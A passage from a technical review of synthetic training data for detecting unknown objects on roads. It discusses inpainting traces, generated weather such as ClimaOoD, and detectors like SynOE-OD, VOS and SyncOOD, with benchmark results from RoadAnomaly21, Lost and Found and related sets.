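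If the decoder produces the entire image, its trace no longer separates known from unknown pixels within that image. Training images without an inserted object must also go through the autoencoder, because otherwise the trace shows which images contain an unknown object.

### Whether anomaly detectors use the trace

Although a forensic detector can find decoder traces, an anomaly detector may not rely on them. Rajan and colleagues deliberately made the trace almost the only difference between their two sets of images. An inpainted crocodile on a road also has an unfamiliar shape and texture, which an anomaly detector may learn more easily than the trace.

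The frozen layers in RPL and Mask2Anomaly may also limit what these detectors learn from the trace. In the comparison by Rajan and colleagues, one detector used CLIP, a general-purpose image model, with all layers frozen and trained only a final layer on top. It recognised 70% of Stable Diffusion images but also flagged 46% of real photographs. Fully fine-tuned networks did far better. Frozen features may therefore carry little of the trace, although CLIP is quite different from a segmentation network.

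The best evidence that detectors don't rely heavily on the decoder trace comes from experiments by de Jorge and colleagues. Their detectors trained on inpainted objects also did well on real and pasted objects, which carry no such trace, so they can't have depended mainly on it. They could still use it as a supporting cue, which would inflate their scores on inpainted test objects.

A simple control would measure this by passing a car or an empty stretch of road from a Cityscapes test image through the autoencoder, copying it back and checking whether its anomaly score rises. The content is familiar, so a rise would have to come from decoding or copying.

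### Remedies

Passing the whole image through the same autoencoder is the most direct remedy, but the training images then lose fine detail that the test photographs still have. This introduces a new domain shift and could make small, distant obstacles harder to learn. The fine-tuned MMFusion also shows that some difference between painted and reconstructed regions can remain.

Another way to weaken the shortcut would be to inpaint known objects too and keep their ordinary labels. If a training set contained as many decoded pixels of cars and people as of unknown objects, only half the pixels with the trace would be labeled "unknown", even with hard masks. De Jorge and colleagues inpainted known classes to train ordinary segmentation networks. For Segmenter, adding these to the inpainted animals raised mIoU on known classes in Pascal photographs from 79.1 to 89.6 and left the Cityscapes result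 almost unchanged. A network can evidently learn to label a generated car as a car, but these networks were not trained to produce an anomaly score.

A version that takes less compute would encode and decode existing cars and patches of road, paste them back into the image and keep their labels. This needs no denoising and can't produce the wrong object. It would train the network to ignore the decoder's traces, but not any additional traces from the denoising steps.

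Compression, blur and noise weaken the trace without removing it. Corvi2023's accuracy on fully decoded images fell from 94.2% to 80.3% after JPEG compression at quality 80, to 76.8% after a strong blur, and to 83.3% after smoothing and the addition of realistic sensor noise. Training on such distortions can also teach a network to detect the trace despite them. Rajan and colleagues trained a classifier this way, and it still recognised 86.5% of Stable Diffusion images after a random mixture of compression, blur, resizing and colour changes.

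Redrawing the finished picture with another generative network has a stronger effect. Mareen and colleagues enlarged their edited photographs fourfold with Real-ESRGAN, a network that adds plausible detail, and then shrank them back. For images in which only the edited region was decoded, CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.07 and TruFor's from 0.78 to 0.22. Neither method had been retrained on the redrawn images, so retraining might recover some of the loss.

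No driving study seems to have tried the first two remedies, whole-image decoding and inpainted known objects as negatives, when training an anomaly detector. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* restores the original pixels wherever the generator has repainted a known object, which discards objects that could serve as such negatives. Lis and colleagues trained a road-obstacle detector with and without added noise, but they cut their obstacles out of Cityscapes photographs, so the comparison doesn't test whether noise hides a decoder trace on inserted objects.

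## Generating unknown objects in fog, rain, snow and unfamiliar roads

Pasting and POC insert new objects but leave the rest of the street unchanged. Nearly every pixel labelled "known" in training therefore comes from a Cityscapes street in daylight and good weather, and the only pixels that look different belong to inserted objects. A network can fit these labels by flagging anything that doesn't look like Cityscapes, but on real roads it would then also flag rain and night sky. Two systems from 2025 aim to make detectors more reliable in bad weather, one by generating new objects for the existing streets and the other by generating the street and its weather as well.

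### What smog does to a detector trained on clear streets

In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) added random smog, colour shifts and blur to the 30 public images of Fishyscapes Static. The objects and streets stayed the same, so the added disturbance must have caused any change in the results. The table gives AP, then FPR95.

| Detector | Original images | With smog, colour shifts and blur |
|---|---|---|
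| Softmax confidence | 19.1% / 24.0% | 10.5% / 100% |
| Entropy detector of Chan and colleagues | 72.9% / 13.6% | 52.3% / 100% |
| PEBAL | 92.1% / 1.5% | 57.0% / 97.2% |
| PEBAL, normalised with the test image's own statistics | 86.5% / 2.3% | 82.0% / 4.3% |

On the disturbed images, the first three detectors had a worse FPR95 than random scores would give. PEBAL still gave many unknown pixels its highest scores, which is why its AP was as high as 57%.

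The bottom row helps to explain the failure. PEBAL's normalisation layers subtract a stored average from each feature and divide by a stored spread, both taken from clear streets. When the layers used the test image's average and spread instead, FPR95 on the disturbed images fell from 97.2% to 4.3%. The network could evidently still tell the objects from the street, but the stored values no longer fitted the image.

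This correction lowers AP on clear images, so ATTA applies it more strongly to images that differ more from the training data. On the web photographs in RoadAnomaly, that step alone raised PEBAL's AP from 45.1% to 55.8%. Generated weather should be compared with corrections like this, which need no new training data.

Similar problems occur on real roads. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) shows that RbA, Mask2Anomaly and a new detector raise many false alarms on Indian roads, and more at night. Weather also affects lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In *DriveOSS* (2026), a lidar and camera dataset of unknown objects, visibly fewer pulses return from the road surface in rain.

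Images with generated weather address the problem through their labels, which separate unknown objects from unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a training image shows a sofa on a foggy highway. The sofa covers perhaps 2% of the image and is labeled "unknown", while the fog, guardrail and wet asphalt are all labeled "known". A network that flags everything unlike Cityscapes would get the other 98% wrong.

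### Real photographs of unknown objects in bad weather

For *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, Song Xia and colleagues collected ComsAmy, a test set of 468 web photographs with 48 types of unknown object. 250 of the photographs show clear weather, and 218 were taken in rain, fog, frost, blizzards or sandstorms, or at night. The settings include highways, forests and deserts. An object counts as unknown if it belongs to no Cityscapes class, could get in the car's way and is big or heavy enough to matter in a collision. The evaluation ignores objects that meet only the first condition, such as a roadside billboard.

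| Detector | Clear weather, AP / FPR95 | Bad weather, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.9% / 68.3% | 19.3% / 83.1% |
| PEBAL | 40.4% / 55.4% | 21.3% / 84.2% |
| RPL | 65.4% / 43.6% | 49.7% / 61.4% |

Unknown objects cover 13% of the pixels in ComsAmy, so PEBAL's 21.3% is not far above chance. The weather may not explain the whole drop, because the two groups of photographs also differ in objects and places. On average across RPL and Mask2Anomaly, sandstorms, blizzards and rain lowered scores the most, while night, frost and fog lowered them less.

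### New objects for the old streets

The synthesizer by Xia and colleagues is meant to keep detectors from learning the unnatural relations of light, position and size between a pasted object and its street:

1. Stable Diffusion generates an object in a separate picture, from a prompt such as "One dog in the wild".
2. A network called U2-Net outlines whatever stands out most in the picture. Unlike GSAM in the POC pipeline, it doesn't look for a named object, so it can't confirm that the generator painted the right thing.
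3. A harmonisation program searches a Cityscapes image for a suitable position and adjusts the object's size and lighting.
4. The program copies the object into the street with the same formula as AnomalyMix.

This method still pastes objects into photographs, but the objects are better and fit better. Their outlines are as sharp as in AnomalyMix, and the weather is still whatever it was in the Cityscapes photograph. The final set has 44,500 objects, with 25,051 generated and 19,449 taken from COCO. A network that relied only on the traces Stable Diffusion leaves in the pixels would therefore miss the 44% of objects that come from photographs.

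### Energy and entropy together

The second part of the method, energy-entropy learning, changes the anomaly score and the loss. RPL and PEBAL use the free energy $E$, which is high when no class gets a high score. Xia and colleagues noticed that many ordinary background pixels also have a high free energy, although the network is quite sure of their class. They therefore add the entropy $H$ of the class probabilities:

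$$s = E + \alpha H, \qquad \alpha = 1$$

Some invented scores for three classes show how this could help in rain:

| Pixel | Class scores | $E$ | $H$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | (9, 1, 0) | −9.00 | 0.00 | −9.00 |
| Road in heavy rain | (3, −2, −2) | −3.01 | 0.08 | −2.93 |
| Unknown object | (2, 1.8, 1.7) | −2.94 | 1.09 | −1.85 |

Free energy barely separates the wet road from the object because rain has lowered all the class scores, but entropy separates them easily because "road" still scores well above the other classes on the wet road. If rain also made the road hard to distinguish from the sidewalk, the wet road's entropy would rise and entropy's advantage over free energy would shrink.

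RPL's loss pushes up the free energy of every pasted pixel with the same force until it reaches zero. The new loss converts the free energy into a probability, $\sigma(E)=1/(1+e^{-E})$, and penalises pasted pixels by $-\log\sigma(E)$ and street pixels by $-\log(1-\sigma(E))$. A further term rewards high entropy on pasted pixels. The correction to a street pixel is proportional to $\sigma(E)$, which is 0.002 at $E=-6$ and 0.27 at $E=-1$, so street pixels that resemble outliers get about a hundred times as much correction as familiar ones. But all the training streets are clear, so these pixels come from unusual parts of Cityscapes scenes and include no snowy roads.

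### How much the new objects helped

An ablation adds the parts to RPL one at a time. Every version uses 44,500 objects, and all three test sets contain only real photographs.

| Training and score | Lost and Found, AP / FPR95 | RoadAnomaly, AP / FPR95 | ComsAmy, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted objects | 66.7% / 3.7% | 67.7% / 25.7% | 59.4% / 50.7% |
| Synthesizer | 71.0% / 1.7% | 67.7% / 24.8% | 63.9% / 43.0% |
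| Synthesizer, combined score | 75.5% / 1.6% | 68.3% / 21.2% | 66.0% / 39.8% |
| Synthesizer, combined score, new loss | 77.9% / 1.1% | 74.2% / 16.7% | 66.1% / 38.8% |

The synthesizer alone raised AP by about four points each on Lost and Found and ComsAmy but did not change it on RoadAnomaly. The average gain is 2.9 points, less than half the 6.1-point overall gain that Xia and colleagues report, so their overall column isn't the average of the three test sets.

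If unnatural relations were the main problem with pasted objects, removing those relations should also have helped on RoadAnomaly. The ablation can't show whether they are the main problem, because the synthesizer changes the kinds of object, their positions, their sizes and their lighting all at once. Inserting known objects would test Xia and colleagues' argument directly, but they don't do this.

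The baseline leaves out the unedited COCO photographs and the contrastive loss used in the full version of RPL. With ordinary pasting, the full version reached an AP of 70.6% on Lost and Found and 71.6% on RoadAnomaly. The synthesizer matched it on Lost and Found but scored four points lower on RoadAnomaly.

The full method's AP on RoadAnomaly rose from 65.7% with 11,125 objects to 69.3% with 22,250 and 74.2% with 44,500. The size of this improvement is a little surprising, because a single category of pasted object had provided most of the gain for PEBAL.

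None of this closed the gap between good and bad weather. The complete method raised RPL's AP by 7.1 points in clear weather and 5.0 in bad weather, but lowered its FPR95 by 10.7 points in clear weather and 14.1 in bad weather. On ComsAmy as a whole, Mask2Anomaly's AP rose by 4.1 points and its FPR95 fell from 60.2% to 42.5%. These improvements are useful but general, as one would expect from training data that contains no weather effects.

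### Generating the street along with the object

*ClimaOoD* goes further and generates the background too. Its pipeline, ClimaDrive, starts from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset with labels for weather, type of place and time of day:

1. Take a segmentation map, which records where the road, cars and buildings are.
2. Write a prompt that combines an automatic caption of the scene with the chosen weather, place and time.
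3. Generate a street image with Stable Diffusion. An added network, ControlNet, steers it so that the new image follows the map.
4. Choose a box for the unknown object in the drivable part of the map.
5. Paint the object into the box, with a prompt that names both the object and the scene, such as a dog in a rainy tunnel.
6. Outline the object with GSAM and smooth the outline.

The map fixes the layout and the prompt controls the appearance, so the same junction can appear in sunshine, snow or darkness. Since the layout doesn't change, the map also shows where an object can stand.

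In the fourth step, the program samples 64 boxes on the drivable area and shrinks them with distance. The height of a box is $h=H/y$, where $H$ is the height of the image and $y$ is the box's vertical position. Boxes near the car are meant to be larger, so $y$ must be the distance from the bottom of the image. A detection network then learns to predict such boxes for new scenes.

Even then, the rule is only approximate. On a flat road with the horizon 360 rows above the bottom of the image, an object that moves from 180 to 350 rows above the bottom should shrink to an eighteenth of its height, according to the perspective formula of Lis and colleagues. Under $h=H/y$ it shrinks only to about half, so distant objects come out far too large. The rule also doesn't account for the type of object, so it gives a dog and a sofa the same box.

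To test whether the placement makes the images more realistic, the group compared how uncertain segmentation networks are about the generated objects with how uncertain they are about the real objects in RoadAnomaly21. The two had a correlation of 0.86 with the full pipeline and 0.77 without the perspective rule. The group doesn't report how the rule affects a detector trained on the images.

Generating everything also comes close to two of the remedies for pixel traces, because Stable Diffusion's decoder computes the street as well as the object, and generated cars and people count as known. The group had other reasons for this design and doesn't test its effect on the traces. (The object comes from a second round of painting, so it may still carry a slightly different trace.)

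Weather can also create a new cue, as the fog in Fishyscapes Static may do. ClimaDrive paints the object after the fog, so an object that the generator makes too crisp stands out from the haze. The prompt and surrounding pixels should usually prevent this.

The dataset has 10,230 generated images with 93 types of unknown object. It covers six weather and lighting conditions (clear, cloudy, rain, fog, snow and night) and six kinds of place (city street, highway, tunnel, gas station, residential area and parking lot). That makes 36 combinations, with an average of about 284 images each.

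### Results on real photographs

The group trained four detectors on the generated images and compared them with the same detectors trained on their original data. The fourth detector, UNO, adds a class for outliers to the network. The table shows AP with the original data, then with the generated images.

| Test photographs | RbA | RPL | Mask2Anomaly | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 78.3% → 81.3% | 70.6% → 75.9% | 69.5% → 74.2% | 74.5% → 80.1% |
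| RoadAnomaly | 88.6% → 90.5% | 71.6% → 78.9% | 80.1% → 83.7% | 87.2% → 89.8% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 89.4% → 91.3% | 88.5% → 91.1% | 95.5% → 95.0% | 90.3% → 92.0% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 98.4% → 98.0% | 96.7% → 97.5% | 92.8% → 95.3% | 80.1% → 84.4% |

AP rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average, and FPR95 also fell in 14. All four detectors improved on RoadAnomaly, as they should with more varied backgrounds. POC, which put its objects in Cityscapes streets, had brought no consistent gain on web photographs.

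The baseline is less certain than in the POC experiments. RPL's starting values are almost identical to the published ones, so *ClimaOoD* probably copied them instead of retraining the detector under the same conditions. Its ablation attributes these values to training on "copy-paste and text-to-image data", although the published RPL used only COCO material. The values for RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 also match those for the public sets, which contain only 10 and 30 images, so a gain of one or two points means little.

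### Better objects or more varied streets

The ablation trains RbA and RPL on three sets of equal size. These are the results on RoadAnomaly21:

| Training set | RbA, AP / FPR95 | RPL, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 89.4% / 8.4% | 88.5% / 7.2% |
| Generated, only clear city streets | 90.2% / 8.0% | 89.8% / 6.9% |
| Generated, all weather and places | 91.3% / 7.4% | 91.1% / 6.0% |

Going from clear city streets to all weather and places raised AP by 1.1 points for RbA and 1.3 for RPL, slightly more than the first step did. On RoadObstacle21, the same change raised RPL by 0.6 points and lowered RbA by 0.3.

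The first step changes the backgrounds as well as improving the objects. Even the clear city streets are new, because a generator made them from BDD100K maps. The new backgrounds probably account for at least half of the small gain on RoadAnomaly21. Weather and type of place changed together, so the ablation can't show which of them mattered.

RPL's results on RoadAnomaly support the same conclusion. Xia and colleagues put better objects into Cityscapes streets but gained nothing on RoadAnomaly until they changed the score and the loss. RPL gained 7.3 points with generated streets, from a higher starting value. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but it is hard to explain the difference by the objects alone. Painting the same objects at the same positions into a clear street and a foggy version of it would separate the effect of the street from that of the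 objects.

### Generated test images

ComsAmy contains only real photographs, so its images give the synthesizer of Xia and colleagues no built-in advantage. The types of object in it may give the synthesizer one. Xia and colleagues don't list their prompts or report leaving out the 48 types in the test set, and their example prompt is for a dog. The 93 types in *ClimaOoD* also include animals, which are common in RoadAnomaly. The original versions of the detectors had also trained on COCO animals, so this advantage is probably small.

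ClimaOoD's own test set consists of 1,200 images picked by hand from the 10,230 training images. Training and testing therefore use the same generator, the same types of object and perhaps the same images, so a high score from a detector trained on ClimaOoD would prove very little.

The detailed results on this test set avoid the problem because they come from detectors in their original form, but they raise a doubt about the generated weather. In each of the six kinds of place, RPL's AP was only one to two points lower in bad weather than in clear weather. On the real photographs in ComsAmy, the drop was almost 16 points. ComsAmy includes blizzards and sandstorms, which ClimaOoD lacks, and its two groups of photographs differ in more than weather. But the generated rain and fog may also be too mild. The selection of test images favored those with clear annotations, which would tend to exclude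 images in which fog hides the object.

The group lists frost and night conditions for RoadObstacle21 and only clear weather for its other three real test sets. It cites ComsAmy but reports no results on it. The gains on real photographs are therefore evidence that generated scenes help on unfamiliar roads, but whether generated rain teaches a detector to ignore real rain is still an open question.

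## Training object detectors on inpainted outliers

A segmentation network scores every pixel, so even an object it mistakes for road has an anomaly score that training can raise. An object detector draws boxes only around the things it recognises. If it misses a crate, there is no box to score, and the driving software gets no sign that anything is there.

Ordinary training encourages this because the detector learns to put boxes around labelled objects and to treat everything else as background, including any unlabelled objects in the training images. In use, it starts with about 1,000 candidate boxes, drops those with low confidence and, in most designs, removes duplicates. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, counted how often no box remains with Faster R-CNN, a common detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. After training on BDD100K,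 it produced no box in 59% of test photographs from OpenImages and 45% of those from COCO.

Most methods for unknown objects only score the boxes that survive. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, train such a score on outliers that have no pixels. Just before its final layer, the detector describes each object by a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$, and VOS assumes that these follow a Gaussian distribution for each known class $k$:

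$$p(\mathbf{h}\mid y=k)=\mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_k,\boldsymbol{\Sigma})$$

Each class has its own mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$, and all classes share the covariance $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$. VOS draws points from these distributions and uses only the very unlikely ones as outliers. A small module then learns to separate them from real objects by their free energy. Because the outliers are sampled points rather than edited images, the detector cannot learn to recognize them by seams, mismatched styles or traces left by an image generator.

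With BDD100K for the known classes and COCO for the unknown ones, VOS let 44% of the boxes on COCO images pass as known, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the boxes on known objects. Free energy without outlier training let 60% pass. (Papers on detection also call this number FPR95, although it swaps the roles of known and unknown.)

Such figures exclude every object without a box. If a detector finds three unknown objects out of 100 and flags all three, it gets a perfect score. When Montoya and colleagues counted all the unknown objects, the methods they tested found about 14% of those that resembled a known class. With BDD100K, whose known classes look very different from the test objects, the methods found only 3% to 9%.

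### A benchmark that counts missed objects

Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OoDIS*, gave each unknown object its own label and box in three street datasets: RoadAnomaly21, Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and a 412-photograph version of RoadObstacle21. The number of labelled objects in RoadAnomaly21 rose from 262 to 739, because each sheep in a flock now counts separately.

A predicted box is correct if its overlap with the true box, again measured as intersection over union, reaches a threshold. Box AP averages the AP values at ten thresholds, from 50% to 95% overlap. It is much stricter for small objects. If the predicted box for a crate 20 pixels wide and high is three pixels too far right and three too low, the overlap is 289/511, or 57%, which passes two of the ten thresholds. The same error on an object ten times as wide and high leaves an overlap of 94%, which passes nine.

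Box AP and pixel AP are not comparable. Mask2Anomaly has a pixel AP of about 89% on the hidden RoadAnomaly21 images but a box AP of 1.4%. It forms objects by joining flagged pixels that touch, so it sometimes merges several animals into one object.

### Unknown objects as one more class

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* describes SynOE-OD, which trains a detector to find unknown objects in the same way as it finds cars. Most of the training images come from NuImages, a street dataset for which the group used seven known classes. The method has five steps:

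1. List the objects. ChatGPT supplied 90 things that would be unusual in a street scene. About two thirds are animals, and the rest include furniture, tyres and styrofoam.
2. Choose a region. The program picks a known object to replace or, as in POC, a free stretch of road.
3. Inpaint. The program cuts out a square 128, 256 or 512 pixels wide, depending on the object's size, and enlarges it to 512 pixels if necessary. Stable Diffusion paints an object from the list, and the program pastes the result back.
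4. Check. Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names, searches the crop for the new object and draws a tight box around it.
5. Fine-tune. The detector gets an eighth class, "unknown", and trains on all eight classes with the same losses.

The finished training set has 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 unknown ones. At test time, the detector needs no separate anomaly score.

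### Empty regions and repainted cars

The fourth step must detect the empty regions and repainted cars that Stable Diffusion sometimes produces. When a penguin should have replaced a car, the program uses Grounding DINO to look for both a penguin and a car, because a repainted car would pass a check that only tested whether an object was present and in the right place.

| Grounding DINO finds | Likely reason | What the program does |
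|---|---|---|
| A penguin | The inpainting worked | Labels it "unknown" and uses the new box |
| A car | The model repainted the car | Restores the original pixels and the label "car" |
| Nothing | The region is empty | Deletes the box |

When the program tried to replace 9,952 cars, 1,307 of the replacements were also cars. Without the check, they would have made up about 8% of the objects labelled "unknown", and the detector would have learned that some cars are unknown objects. Restoring the original pixels and labels raised AP on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

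If Grounding DINO misses an object that is really there, deleting its box leaves the object in the image without a label, and the detector learns to treat it as background. To measure the effect, the group left 2,741 painted objects unlabelled. On RoadAnomaly21, AP fell from 26.0% to 20.0% for one detector and from 29.3% to 20.1% for another. Undoing the same inpaintings instead lowered AP by less than one point, so nearly all of the loss came from the missing labels.

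### Results on OoDIS

*On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann, 2024) provides the main baseline. It used Grounding DINO "zero-shot", without any training for this task, and gave it general prompts such as "foreground objects". The SynOE-OD group fine-tuned Grounding DINO and two versions of DINO-DETR, a detector without text input, one smaller (ResNet-50) and one larger (Swin-L). The table gives box AP.

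| Detector | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, zero-shot | 48.5% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| SynOE-OD, smaller DINO-DETR | 48.8% | 26.9% | 35.3% |
| SynOE-OD, larger DINO-DETR | 57.6% | 25.7% | 35.9% |
| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO | 55.6% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

The best results on the three datasets (57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2%) come from two detectors. OoDIS ranks detectors by their average over all images. In December 2024, the leaderboard on CodaLab's *OoDIS* (2024) page listed the zero-shot baseline first, with 36.2%. The fine-tuned Grounding DINO reaches 46.5% when its results are weighted in the same way.

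Ilyas and colleagues also gave the baseline an advantage over SynOE-OD by choosing its prompts separately for each dataset. On RoadObstacle21, "foreground objects" gave an AP of 48.3%, while "unexpected objects on road" gave only 15.2%. The fine-tuned Grounding DINO used one fixed name for the unknown class. Changing that name from "OOD" to "anomaly" raised AP on RoadAnomaly21 from 21.4% to 26.9% but lowered it on Lost and Found from 27.4% to 25.7%.

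These test photographs are all unedited, so what the detectors learned from inpainted objects must largely apply to real ones. The detectors still have trouble with crowds and small objects. On RoadAnomaly21, the fine-tuned Grounding DINO had an AP of 64.2% for large objects and 7.4% for small ones. A training image contains at most three outliers, while a test image may show dozens of sheep.

### Comparison with VOS

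The group also trained VOS on NuImages and compared it with the smaller DINO-DETR. As another baseline, they trained a detector only on known classes and counted all its boxes as unknown objects, whatever their label. The table gives the share of unknown objects found (recall), then the number of false boxes.

| Method | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 | Lost and Found | AP on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
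| Known classes only | 25.5% / 144 | 60.9% / 6,772 | 28.7% / 3,932 | 42.2% |
| VOS | 2.9% / 17 | 39.8% / 2,359 | 17.3% / 921 | 42.0% |
| SynOE-OD | 85.2% / 471 | 57.3% / 1,222 | 64.6% / 2,565 | 40.6% |

VOS trained on NuImages found 16 of the 557 objects in RoadObstacle21. The poor result was not limited to NuImages, since a version trained on BDD100K, tested by Ilyas and colleagues, found only 56. VOS uses its outliers to train the detector to classify objects that already have a box around them, so they do little to help it find a crate that it treats as background.

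Training only on known classes gave the highest recall on RoadAnomaly21, since a box around a cow counted as a detection even if the model labeled it "car". It also produced 6,772 boxes that were counted as false positives, though some were probably correct boxes around real cars.

In this comparison, SynOE-OD lowered AP on known classes by 1.6 points, from 42.2% to 40.6%. Much of the drop probably comes from the objects that the program painted over. In a separate comparison by class, AP fell by 3.5 points for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers. Both are rare, and the program replaced about a third of them. Buses are also rare, but the program replaced none, and their AP fell by only 0.7 points. Painting only on empty road might therefore avoid much of the drop.

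### Amount, content and label quality

A small number of outliers produced most of the gain on RoadObstacle21. The smaller DINO-DETR had an AP of 12.0% there when trained without outliers, and 46.4% when trained with a quarter of the inpainted images, where only 3.3% of all labelled objects were unknown. Using the full set instead of a quarter raised AP to 48.7% on RoadObstacle21 and from 29.9% to 32.2% on Lost and Found, but lowered AP on known classes from 40.0% to 38.7%.

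The choice of objects also had a small effect. Twenty of the 90 objects on the list occur in the test sets. Removing them from the training images lowered the smaller DINO-DETR's AP by at most 1.5 points, and removing 20 others lowered it by at most 0.5. Grounding DINO lost about four points on Lost and Found in both cases, so that loss probably came from reduced variety. This is good evidence that the detectors didn't simply memorise the list. It is weaker evidence of how they handle truly unfamiliar things, because only 11 of the 20 overlapping objects were animals, which left some 50 kinds of animal in training.

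Adding inpainted Cityscapes images raised AP on Lost and Found by 3.3 points for the larger DINO-DETR and 4.3 points for Grounding DINO, but lowered it by 1.3 points for the smaller DINO-DETR. AP on RoadObstacle21 and RoadAnomaly21 hardly changed. Again, images from the Cityscapes camera helped mainly when the test images came from the same camera. Adding BDD100K images, which share no camera with the test sets, raised AP on Lost and Found by about one more point.

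Box quality had by far the largest effect. When the group used the original inpainting boxes without refinement, AP fell from 46.9% to 1.3% on RoadObstacle21 and from 29.3% to 1.9% on Lost and Found. AP on known classes fell by less than a point. The group concludes that label quality matters more than the amount or content of the outliers.

That conclusion is right for box AP, but the size of the drop is a little misleading. Suppose a penguin of 40 by 60 pixels stands in a region of 120 by 80 pixels that used to contain a car. The old box overlaps the penguin's true box by only 25%. If a detector learns to draw such loose boxes, an object it has found still counts as a miss, even at the lowest overlap threshold. The group doesn't report results at lower thresholds, so it is unclear how many objects this detector actually failed to find.

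### Does the detector learn the inpainting?

Because the program restores repainted cars, every inpainted object with a label in training is unknown. Traces left by the generator would therefore predict the label well, as in segmentation. SynOE-OD has no control with inpainted known objects, but two of its other experiments are relevant to this problem.

Longer training made the smaller DINO-DETR worse at finding real obstacles. Its AP on Lost and Found fell from 36.1% after one pass through the training data to 27.5% after four, while its AP on known classes rose from about 34% to 41%. The detector may have come to rely on details that only painted objects have, adapted too closely to NuImages streets, or lost some of the variety from its earlier training. Measuring AP on new painted objects after each pass would help to separate these explanations, because a detector that relies on the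 inpainting should keep improving on those objects.

The other experiment froze the early layers of the larger DINO-DETR, where a network would most easily learn a pixel trace. If the detector relied heavily on such a trace, this should have improved results on real photographs, but AP fell by two to three points on both RoadAnomaly21 and Lost and Found and stayed almost the same on RoadObstacle21. This is evidence against heavy reliance on the trace, although these layers may also have learned something useful about street images.

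### Had the detectors already seen the unknown objects?

A network may already be able to detect an object that is missing from the list of known classes. Both versions of DINO-DETR started from weights pretrained to detect COCO objects, including dogs, sheep, cows and horses. Grounding DINO was pretrained on four other datasets, including Objects365 and V3Det. Most of the unknown objects in RoadAnomaly21 are animals. SynOE-OD may therefore be teaching the detectors to keep detecting objects they could already detect, but under a new label.

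Pretraining alone can't explain the results. The smaller DINO-DETR started from the same COCO weights when it was trained only on known classes, and it reached just 12.0% on RoadObstacle21. Ilyas and colleagues also tested YOLOv8, another detector trained on COCO, without further training on street images. It reached 21.5% AP and produced almost 4,000 false boxes. They also asked whether open-vocabulary detectors, which have trained on "potentially everything", had solved the problem, and found the results promising but far from perfect.

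Still, earlier training probably contributed a lot. A small number of outliers produced most of the gain, and in the smaller DINO-DETR the layers that extract image features stayed frozen, so those features came from earlier training. For Grounding DINO, the check also removes the label from any inpainted object the model doesn't recognise, so the model could already find every labelled outlier from its name.

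*Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) tested a similar concern in image classification. Removing the "unseen" classes from a network's ImageNet training changed its later results only marginally. But that network was trained to classify whole images, whereas the COCO weights come from training to detect the same kinds of object that appear in the tests. A fair check would repeat SynOE-OD with weights pretrained on COCO without any of the test categories, but the group reports no such run.

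### SyncOOD and Dream-Box

Two earlier methods also painted outliers over known objects but didn't add a class for them. *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SyncOOD, which uses GPT-4 to suggest objects that resemble a known class, such as a mannequin for a person, and Stable Diffusion to paint them in place of the originals. SAM, a general segmentation model, then corrects the boxes. The detector doesn't change, but a small classifier is trained on its features to separate the painted objects from the originals. Training uses only pairs that look similar, and leaves out nearly identical ones, which should remove some cases where Stable Diffusion replaced a car with another car.

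With BDD100K as the known data and COCO as the unknown, SyncOOD let 23% of unknown boxes pass as known, about half as many as VOS. As with SynOE-OD, the number of painted objects mattered little, and 2,000 worked almost as well as 14,000. Correcting the boxes mattered much less than in SynOE-OD. With Pascal VOC as the known data, skipping the correction raised the share of unknown boxes that passed only from 36.4% to 39.6%. This supports the view that loose boxes hurt SynOE-OD mainly because its detector learned to draw them, since SyncOOD doesn't change the detector that draws its boxes.

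The surroundings had a larger effect. When Stable Diffusion generated each object in its own picture, 52.0% passed. The classifier could then probably tell the training examples apart by their backgrounds, which doesn't help when an unknown object appears in an ordinary scene.

The test itself allows a similar shortcut, because all known objects come from street images and all unknown ones from COCO photographs. Nekrasov and colleagues criticize a related test for measuring how well a model detects foreign data rather than foreign objects. SyncOOD also can't recover an object the detector has missed.

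In *Dream-Box*, Isaac-Medina and Breckon (2025) at least partly address the missing boxes. They paint strange versions of known objects, such as a transparent or melting dog, and train the region proposals of Faster R-CNN to include them. They then use a separate score based on free energy to decide whether an object is unknown. They rejected the simpler option of adding one class for unknown objects because real ones might look quite different from the generated ones.

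SynOE-OD's results count against this doubt, since its extra class works on real obstacles and still works when 20 object types are removed from training, but they don't refute it, because the two methods use different outliers, detectors and tests. Dream-Box's own alternative did poorly. With Pascal VOC as the known data, it accepted at best 59% of unknown boxes as known, compared with 48% for VOS and 57% for free energy without any outlier training. Its outliers may be part of the reason. Stable Diffusion tended to erase small objects instead of replacing them, so Isaac-Medina and Breckon inpainted only boxes larger than 2,000 pixels. Their measures count only the boxes that the detector predicts, so they can't show whether the trained region proposals helped it overlook fewer objects.

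## Results on photographs of real unknown objects

SynOE-OD's detectors found real obstacles after training on inpainted ones. The usual test of this ability for segmentation networks is SegmentMeIfYouCan, which Chan and colleagues built around two main tasks, called tracks.

In the anomaly track (RoadAnomaly21), a detector must find everything that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, anywhere in the image. Chan and colleagues started from the web photographs in RoadAnomaly, removed those of poor quality or without a clear road, and added 68 new ones. Each photograph shows a different scene, and the unknown objects cover between 0.5% and 40% of the image. Mountains, water and street lights also fit no Cityscapes class, but the evaluation excludes them.

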